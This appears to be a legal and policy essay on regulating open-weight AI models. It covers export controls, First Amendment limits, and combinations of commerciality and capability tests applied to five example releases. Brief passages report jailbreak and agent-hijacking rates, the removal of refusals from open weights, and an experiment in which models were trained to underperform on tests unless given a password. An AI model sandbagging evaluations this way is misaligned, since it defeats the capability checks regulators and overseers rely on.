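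The state laws define the baseline for marginal risk with some care. SB 53 does not count harm from information that people could already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can cite a library or a web page, but not another company's chatbot, so the baseline does not rise with every new AI release. SB 1047 was looser because it excluded information available from any source other than the very large models it covered, so a developer could have cited a smaller AI model.

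In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not for weights that anyone could download. According to a forum post, *The Open Weight Paradox*, the bureau reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publishing open models without a licence outweighed the risks for now. President Trump took office that month, and in May the bureau moved to withdraw the rule before most of it had applied.

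The exemption makes more sense as a concession to the limits of export law than as a security measure, since a licence for closed weights hardly matters once a similar model is free to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used the same kind of power on a closed developer. On 12 June 2026 it informed Anthropic that giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 required a licence. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A letter could not shut down Kimi K3 in the same way, because its weights are open. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk from open models if they apply at the right chokepoints, and the most obvious one is before publication.

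### Exempt if open and American

Stout (2026) observes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the fight over Kimi K3's release in July is less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. The federal framework that followed in August supports this view. Under it, the government reviews the safety of new frontier models, but Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt. Participation is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework's text.

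An exemption from a voluntary review has no direct legal effect, because companies can already skip the review. But it does affect expectations. A closed developer that declines to take part is expected to explain why, while an American open developer is not, even though the open developer is the one that cannot correct a mistake after release.

Accounts differ on whether the framework covers Chinese open models, and nobody can settle the point without the framework's text. The answer may matter less than it seems, because a Chinese company has little reason to join a voluntary American review before release. Once a model's weights are public, the government can examine it without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

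A test based on openness also needs a definition of openness, and an unpublished framework provides none. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025), a law article, proposes a taxonomy of "differential openness" because the parts of an AI system can be open to different degrees. Outsiders cannot tell whether the August exemption covers a model with a restrictive licence, or one that only approved researchers can download.

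The evidence for caring about a model's origin is better than its critics allow. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from a conservative think tank, collects much of it:

- In a 2025 test by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), against 8% for American reference models.
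- Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4.
- CrowdStrike, a security company, found that mentioning topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws, even when the topic had nothing to do with the task.
- CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American ones.

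The institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Its other findings mostly concern risks to people who use a model in good faith, such as a company whose agent gets hijacked or whose software has security flaws. These risks are good reasons for an electricity company to avoid some Chinese models, or for a government to keep those models out of its own networks.

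They are much less informative about deliberate misuse. Resistance to jailbreaks hardly matters once an attacker has the weights and can train the refusals away. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for the technique. An American open model would be just as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one of equal ability.

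It is also getting harder to establish where a model comes from. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot, in turn, built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model and publishes the result, the company's nationality is a poor guide to any backdoors or censorship that the original developer may have left in the weights.

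The exemption makes most sense as industrial policy. Chinese open models had 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to figures the institute cites. If an American developer faced a review that Moonshot did not, more users might turn to Moonshot. That is a much stronger reason to keep the review cheap and quick than to skip it.

### A letter, a reply and a trade

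The July 2026 letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" opposed prohibiting open models but did not ask for an exemption from regulation, and it conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks". Its position does not rule out testing before release. A company that signed it could consistently accept a rule like SB 53, which covers open and closed models in the same way and prohibits neither.

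Dario Amodei replied a few days later and, in the passage CBS News quotes, disputed only the claim about safeguards. Anthropic has some evidence on the related matter of detection. It disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could find, ban and report the accounts because the model runs on servers it oversees. Nobody could have done that with a downloaded model. This supports Amodei on monitoring, but outside researchers develop and test safeguards on open models because they can inspect and modify the models.

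The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and the distillation of their models without being penalised under competition law. The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress, in exchange, require laboratories that use the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. It argues that users choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

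This reverses the usual arrangement by making openness a condition that developers accept in return for a benefit, instead of a ground for excusing them. That exchange avoids much of the legal trouble with compulsory licensing, and the test comes before release, when it can still change something. The institute admits that the published models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to release and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three demands. There might be none if the best Chinese open model could already help an attacker, because a better American one would probably fail an honest test. The schedule would then put pressure on the testers. The scheme also does not cover developers that do not want the safe harbour.

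The other possibility is a ban on open-weight models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like and whether it could be enforced. An American ban on publishing would stop American companies but not Moonshot. A ban on hosting would reach Hugging Face, but copies would move to servers abroad. A ban on use would mostly bind honest businesses. When the article appeared on 4 November 2026, a federal ban still seems to have been under discussion, and no new law or order appears to have imposed one.

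### Whether free speech protects only free releases

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it is published. If model weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them would be very hard to defend in court.

Supporters of that view often start with Daniel Bernstein. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to share it because of export restrictions. A federal district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were speech. Bernstein was giving his work away, so he is a clear example of a non-commercial publisher. But an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues against any general right to distribute weights and notes that the court treated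 source code as speech because people write it in a language other people can read. People don't write or read model weights, so the case may not extend to them. It is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because an appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999 and then withdrew its opinion.

A second article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity, and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". If they did, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. The article concedes that its argument is contestable. The comparison is also insufficient, because something made from speech is not necessarily speech itself.

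Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between them. If ChatGPT states that Paul is the best Beatle, everyone at OpenAI may disagree, so it is hard to see whose opinion the law would suppress. The article accepts that weights and outputs may still have some protection and that particular laws could be unconstitutional. This position seems the most plausible of the three because the outcome depends on what a law forbids.

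None of these arguments depends on the release being non-commercial. American courts protect newspapers and novels even though they are sold, and the weaker protection for "commercial speech" applies to advertising, not to everything that is sold. A company that sells model weights would have about as good a claim to protection as a student who gives them away.

Giving something away does not guarantee protection either. In a 2001 case, a hacker magazine had posted a free program for unlocking DVDs. The appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order to take the program down, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. That reasoning supports a condition based on a model's capabilities more readily than a rule that singles out models from a particular country or with a particular political slant. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in treating it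 as settled that restrictions on publishing code face the strictest review.

Commerciality may matter for duties to disclose. American courts have generally been more willing to let the government require plain factual statements from businesses about their products than to let it compel speech from private individuals. Requiring OpenAI to publish a transparency report about a paid model is therefore easier to defend than requiring the same report from a volunteer. The revenue floor in the three state laws happens to help, because it exempts individuals and small groups from the longest reports. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models would have been much more exposed to challenge.

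In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (28 October 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. These protections would follow the film-censorship cases of the 1960s, in which the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and prove their case at a prompt court hearing. For open weights, this could let developers publish unless the government objects within, say, 60 days and then persuades a judge. Volunteers would need these protections more than companies do, because companies can pay lawyers to wait out a slow regulator, while volunteers will probably give up.

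## Combined rules tested on five example releases

A law can test for both commerciality and capability. How it combines the two tests matters most when they give different results, as with a capable model that isn't sold or a harmless one that is.

### Three ways to combine the tests

Under a both-tests rule, a release is exempt only if it is non-commercial and its capability is below a set level. The EU AI Act already applies this kind of rule to its two documentation duties, since a release loses the exemption if it is monetised or poses systemic risk.

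Under a switch rule, exemption depends on commerciality up to the capability level. Above that level, nobody is exempt, whether commercial or not.

If the law has only one set of duties, the both-tests rule and the switch rule exempt the same releases, the non-commercial ones below the level. They differ when lawmakers set lighter duties below the level and heavier ones above it. They can also differ when nobody knows how capable a model is. A both-tests rule would normally require the publisher to show that the model is below the level, whereas a switch rule would let a non-commercial publisher keep the exemption until a regulator shows that the model is above it. The switch rule is easier on a volunteer who cannot afford tests, but the regulator may not be able to show that a model is above the level until its files are public.

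A duty-by-duty rule has no single exemption, but sets a condition for each duty based on the reason for that duty. Strict liability suits publishers who can spread its cost through their prices, so it depends on income, as does paperwork. Testing before release protects strangers from what a model can do, so it depends on the model's capability, even when the publisher has no income. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers are debating whether open-weight models need special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or special exemptions. A duty-by-duty rule can combine such requirements with exemptions from other duties.

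### Five releases under four rules

Suppose a law has three duties: strict liability, documentation, and testing before release, with a ban on publishing if the tests find a grave risk. The capability level is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, as in the AI Act. A release is commercial if its publisher monetises it, as in the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the duty-by-duty rule, a publisher also counts as having income if it earns money from a business that the release promotes.

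The five releases are:

- a volunteer's fine-tune of a small open model, which teaches it to write better Basque,
- a publicly funded university's general-purpose model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,
- a large company's free near-frontier model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which anyone can run anywhere but which promotes the company's cloud service,
- a start-up's small model for drafting replies to customers' emails, which it sells as a download,
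- a non-profit laboratory's free model for designing proteins, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Release | Commerciality only | Capability only | Both tests | Duty by duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's fine-tune | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | No duties |
| University model | Exempt | All three duties | All three duties | Testing |
| Company's free model | Exempt | All three duties | All three duties | All three duties |
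| Start-up's paid model | All three duties | Exempt | All three duties | Liability and documentation |
| Protein design model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | No duties, unless biology has its own trigger for testing |

The switch rule would give the same results as the both-tests rule. One can judge the results by asking whether each duty prevents enough harm to outweigh its costs, including the loss of any releases it stops, as in the earlier cost-benefit example. This method somewhat favours the duty-by-duty rule, since that rule also considers duties one at a time.

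**The volunteer's fine-tune.** All the rules exempt the volunteer, which is right for a small model. If the volunteer had instead removed the safeguards from Kimi K3, every rule except commerciality only would require testing. That testing would be pointless if Moonshot had already tested K3 without its safeguards. A sensible law would let people who modify a model rely on the original publisher's tests unless their changes could add a dangerous ability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, similarly recommends that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after a material change, for example to its training data or the tools it can use.

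**The university model.** This release would be much larger than any the Swiss universities have described. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on their first model, gives its training compute as 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and estimates that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. The hypothetical model needs 7.4 times as much compute, so training it on the same chips would take about 22 months. A university would need a larger machine, though one of a plausible size.

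A rule based only on commerciality would let the university publish the model without testing it. Under the capability-only and both-tests rules, the university would have to test the model and would also be strictly liable for defects in it, even though it gives the model away. It might then decide not to publish. The duty-by-duty rule would require only the testing.

A university can do that testing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the team behind the next Apertus model checked each release candidate. They ran standard safety benchmarks, and then human reviewers examined each candidate and could block it. The team also removed the refusals from each candidate, tested the resulting versions, and gave outside evaluators early access to them. The criteria for the manual review are secret because they could help malicious users, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict it was. But the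 team did test the version an attacker would use, which many companies do not report doing.

The duty-by-duty rule makes one mistake here if "paperwork" includes the test results. A regulator needs those results most for the strongest models, and writing them down is very little work compared with 22 months of computing. The testing duty should therefore include a report to the regulator, even when the publisher is exempt from everything else.

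**The company's free model.** The commerciality test exempts this model because the cloud service is a separate business that nobody has to use. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines ways that companies could follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. One worry is "AI dumping", in which a large company gives a model away to protect its market position. An exemption would then subsidise that strategy.

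The other three rules impose all the duties, but only because the invented model is above 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was free but fell below that level, so the capability-only and both-tests rules would exempt it. Under the duty-by-duty rule, OpenAI would still be liable and have to provide documentation. It would not have to do testing, which is the duty that matters most for such a model.

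**The start-up's paid model.** The commerciality-only and both-tests rules would make the start-up check whether its email assistant can help build a biological weapon. A capability-only rule would regulate too little, because a customer who paid for the model and lost data through a defect would have no claim without proving fault. The duty-by-duty rule gives the customer a claim without proof of fault and doesn't require the start-up to run the weapons tests.

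Documentation could still be a burden. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the AI Act's requirements could add as much as 17% to development costs, or €170,000 for a start-up that spent €1 million. That is an upper estimate for the Act's requirements in general, and a few pages of documentation for a small model should cost far less.

**The protein design model.** Nothing in the table covers this release unless the law has a separate trigger for biology. ESM3, a real protein design model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, raises the same problem. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk. That would require ESM3 to count as a general-purpose model, which the Commission's guidelines make unlikely.

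It is also unclear whether such a model should be tested. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports. The US National Academies found that biological design tools cannot currently produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while the think tank RAND was more worried about how quickly general-purpose models are approaching expert level in biology. Both agreed that making a biological weapon still takes considerable expertise. Requiring tests of every protein model would mostly produce reassuring results and burden small laboratories.

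A narrower trigger could cover only models whose training data include viruses that infect people. A laboratory could avoid it by leaving those data out, which would be welcome. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai cites studies in which models trained without hazardous material resisted later attempts to train it in far better than models patched afterwards. It also notes that users can still give such a model the missing information while running it.

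The duty-by-duty rule can apply this trigger to the testing duty alone. Adding it to a capability-only or both-tests rule would also subject the non-profit laboratory to strict liability and documentation duties.

### Errors, costs and loopholes

The **commerciality-only** rule wrongly requires tests from the start-up and wrongly exempts the university and the company. It is the easiest rule to apply, since a regulator can usually read the licence and check for a price or a compulsory data form. It is also easy to get around, because a company can give the model away and charge for a related product or service.

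**Capability only** wrongly burdens the university with strict liability, and wrongly spares the start-up and perhaps the protein laboratory. The rule takes little work to apply to small models. *Thomson* (2026), a report on two language models, estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the larger model would have taken 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU threshold. A start-up with a similarly small model can do this calculation in an afternoon and needs no further assessment under this rule.

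Applying the rules costs more near the threshold, where small details decide the result and lawyers get involved. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that even one of the most advanced models should be classified as having systemic risk only if it actually poses such a risk, which near-perfect safeguards might prevent. On that reading, every publisher above the threshold would have a reason to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. The Commission rejects this argument, which would be particularly weak for open weights.

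A capable developer can easily game a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below it: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. A threshold based on test scores has a different loophole. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to do badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test.

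Requiring a release to pass **both tests** wrongly burdens the university with strict liability and the start-up with testing. It may wrongly spare the protein laboratory, and it spares a company whose free model is strong but just below the compute level. The rule takes little more work to apply than the commerciality test, because a regulator needs to measure capability only if a release is non-commercial. To game it, a publisher has to make a release look both non-commercial and weak, which is harder than either alone, though gpt-oss-120b would pass without any gaming.

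**Duty by duty** gets the fewest of the five releases wrong, but it would wrongly make a large company strictly liable for a harmless free library because the library promotes the company's other products. Some companies would stop publishing such libraries. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this under the European Commission's draft guidance, because a company does not monetise a free library merely by making its other products more attractive. The duty-by-duty rule also takes the most work to apply, since someone has to settle both questions for many releases and trace indirect income. A company could get around the income condition by handing its model to a friendly foundation, but the foundation would still have to test the model, so the company would gain less than under a commerciality test.

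Yew and colleagues recommend that independent third parties assess risks, and that technical standards define what a developer must publish to count as open and how to count compute when training is spread over many machines. They accept that any written law has loopholes, and that these sometimes lead to useful inventions. Independent assessment seems the more valuable proposal, because it also addresses a problem Seger and colleagues raised in 2023, that developers may choose friendly assessors.

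### Staged release

No published proposal matches the duty-by-duty rule exactly, but several contain parts of it. The oldest is staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and can stop before publishing the weights. Seger and colleagues recommended it so that developers could see how people use and misuse a model while they could still change course. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, giving research institutions early access to study the model's biases and ways to detect its output.

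The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai turns staged release into a system of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The framework gives Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access through an API, and then it published the weights. Because Z.ai is describing its own conduct, this is evidence that a company can manage such a delay, but not that the tests were good.

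The zones set the amount of checking by how a model compares with the best closed ones, regardless of commerciality. Models that surpass them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below need only simplified checks. The framework also holds that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can monitor or withdraw it. This is a good reason to require testing of open releases at a lower level of ability than paid services, and it weighs against exempting models because they are open.

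While a model is available only through an API, users cannot freely fine-tune the weights or strip out the refusals. The misuse a developer sees at that stage will therefore understate what happens after the weights are released, a weakness that supporters of staged release rarely stress. The early stages are useful for finding faults and warning defenders, but they cannot replace tests on a model without its safeguards.

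Someone also has to decide who gets early access. Seger and colleagues expected developers to favour outsiders who serve the developers' market interests, and suggested that an independent body should choose instead. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. A company that sells access to a model while keeping it in the yellow zone for a year has a financial reason to be cautious, so a law would need a deadline or an outside reviewer.

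The cost falls hardest on publishers without income. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests restricting downloads the way medical databases such as the UK Biobank do, by checking researchers before giving them access. The think tank acknowledges that such schemes need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, and expects developers who value openness to pay for them. It is fair to ask that of Z.ai but not of a volunteer. A university could probably manage it, especially if a public computing centre ran the access scheme. The think tank also accepts that some future models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

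### Who pays for the tests

A testing duty without funding could stop non-commercial releases that would do more good than harm. The obvious remedy is for the state to pay when the publisher cannot. De Gregorio comes closest to proposing this. He wants public bodies and companies to jointly test important open-weight models for hacking abilities before release, and suggests grants and tax credits for developers who test and document their models well. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government institutes develop the tests and the risk thresholds, and warns that the EU could otherwise examine closed models closely and equally capable open ones hardly at all.

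Neither proposal reserves the help for publishers without income, but there is a good case for doing so, because companies such as OpenAI and Z.ai can pay for their own tests. Non-commercial releases above 10²⁵ FLOP should be rare, since neither Falcon 180B nor the first Apertus model reached that level. A public fund for them might therefore handle only a few cases a year, although a trigger for biological models would add more.

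The testers would need to know that a release was coming. The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would help, because it would also record whether a model is open-source. A public institute could then offer a test. The proposal's penalties would work badly on these publishers, though. One is a fine based on a percentage of annual turnover, which would be zero for a publisher with no turnover. The other would require businesses to use only registered models, which would give a university a strong reason to register but would not affect anyone who downloads a model to commit a crime.

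Public testing also creates a conflict of interest when the state has paid for the model. A government that used 22 months of a supercomputer's time on a national model will not be eager to hear that it cannot be published. Testers from another country's institute would be more credible. Testers would also need a deadline, because a long queue could block a release even if nobody had decided to block it.

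There are two objections to testing itself. De Gregorio would focus most regulation on how people use AI in fields such as finance and health care, and avoid heavy burdens on developers of general models, particularly open ones. That suits ordinary errors, because a bank can check the model it uses, but it does not suit deliberate misuse, because a criminal will not do the same. Basdevant and colleagues object that a model lacks the context needed to judge misuse, and that for some harms, such as fake sexual images, adversarial testing is more useful for learning what attackers can now do than for deciding whether someone can misuse a model. They are right about the images, since almost any good image generator will fail such a test. The objection is weaker for hacking, because tests can distinguish a model that completes an attack from one that gets stuck halfway.

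### Conditional safe harbours

A conditional safe harbour protects a developer from certain legal claims if it meets certain standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one for companies that join a private oversight scheme. It would protect them from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing their models, and the purpose is to give companies a reason to take part. They would still be liable for harm from their own use of the models and under statutes such as consumer protection law. De Gregorio suggests a similar safe harbour for developers who follow good practice in testing, transparency and release, with open-weight models particularly in mind. (The antitrust safe harbour that the Manhattan Institute proposes is a different bargain, in which companies would have to publish models.)

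One variant of the private governance proposal would limit the protection to harm below a set size, such as property damage of less than $500 million. In the other, courts would presume against all tort claims, not just those over misuse, but claimants could try to overturn that presumption.

A safe harbour is more valuable to developers when the claims it blocks would be more likely to succeed. Seger and colleagues point out that liability is hard to enforce when a malicious person uses a model to cause harm, because the victim has to trace the harm to that particular model and show that its developer caused it. If few such claims would succeed, few developers will do expensive tests to avoid them. They therefore treat liability as a complement to regulation, since only regulation can require anything before release. They add that regulation usually costs more to comply with, and that the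 companies it covers may gain influence over it.

Among the five example releases, a safe harbour would help the large company most, because it has enough money to be worth suing. If the company's model were just below the capability level, like gpt-oss-120b, the safe harbour could give it a reason to run tests that the law did not require. The duty-by-duty rule already frees volunteers and universities from strict liability, so a safe harbour would add only protection from negligence claims. The $500 million limit would also matter little to them. Liability above that amount would not compensate the victims of a disaster and would do little to deter a publisher who could never pay, so for these releases the law has to rely on the tests.
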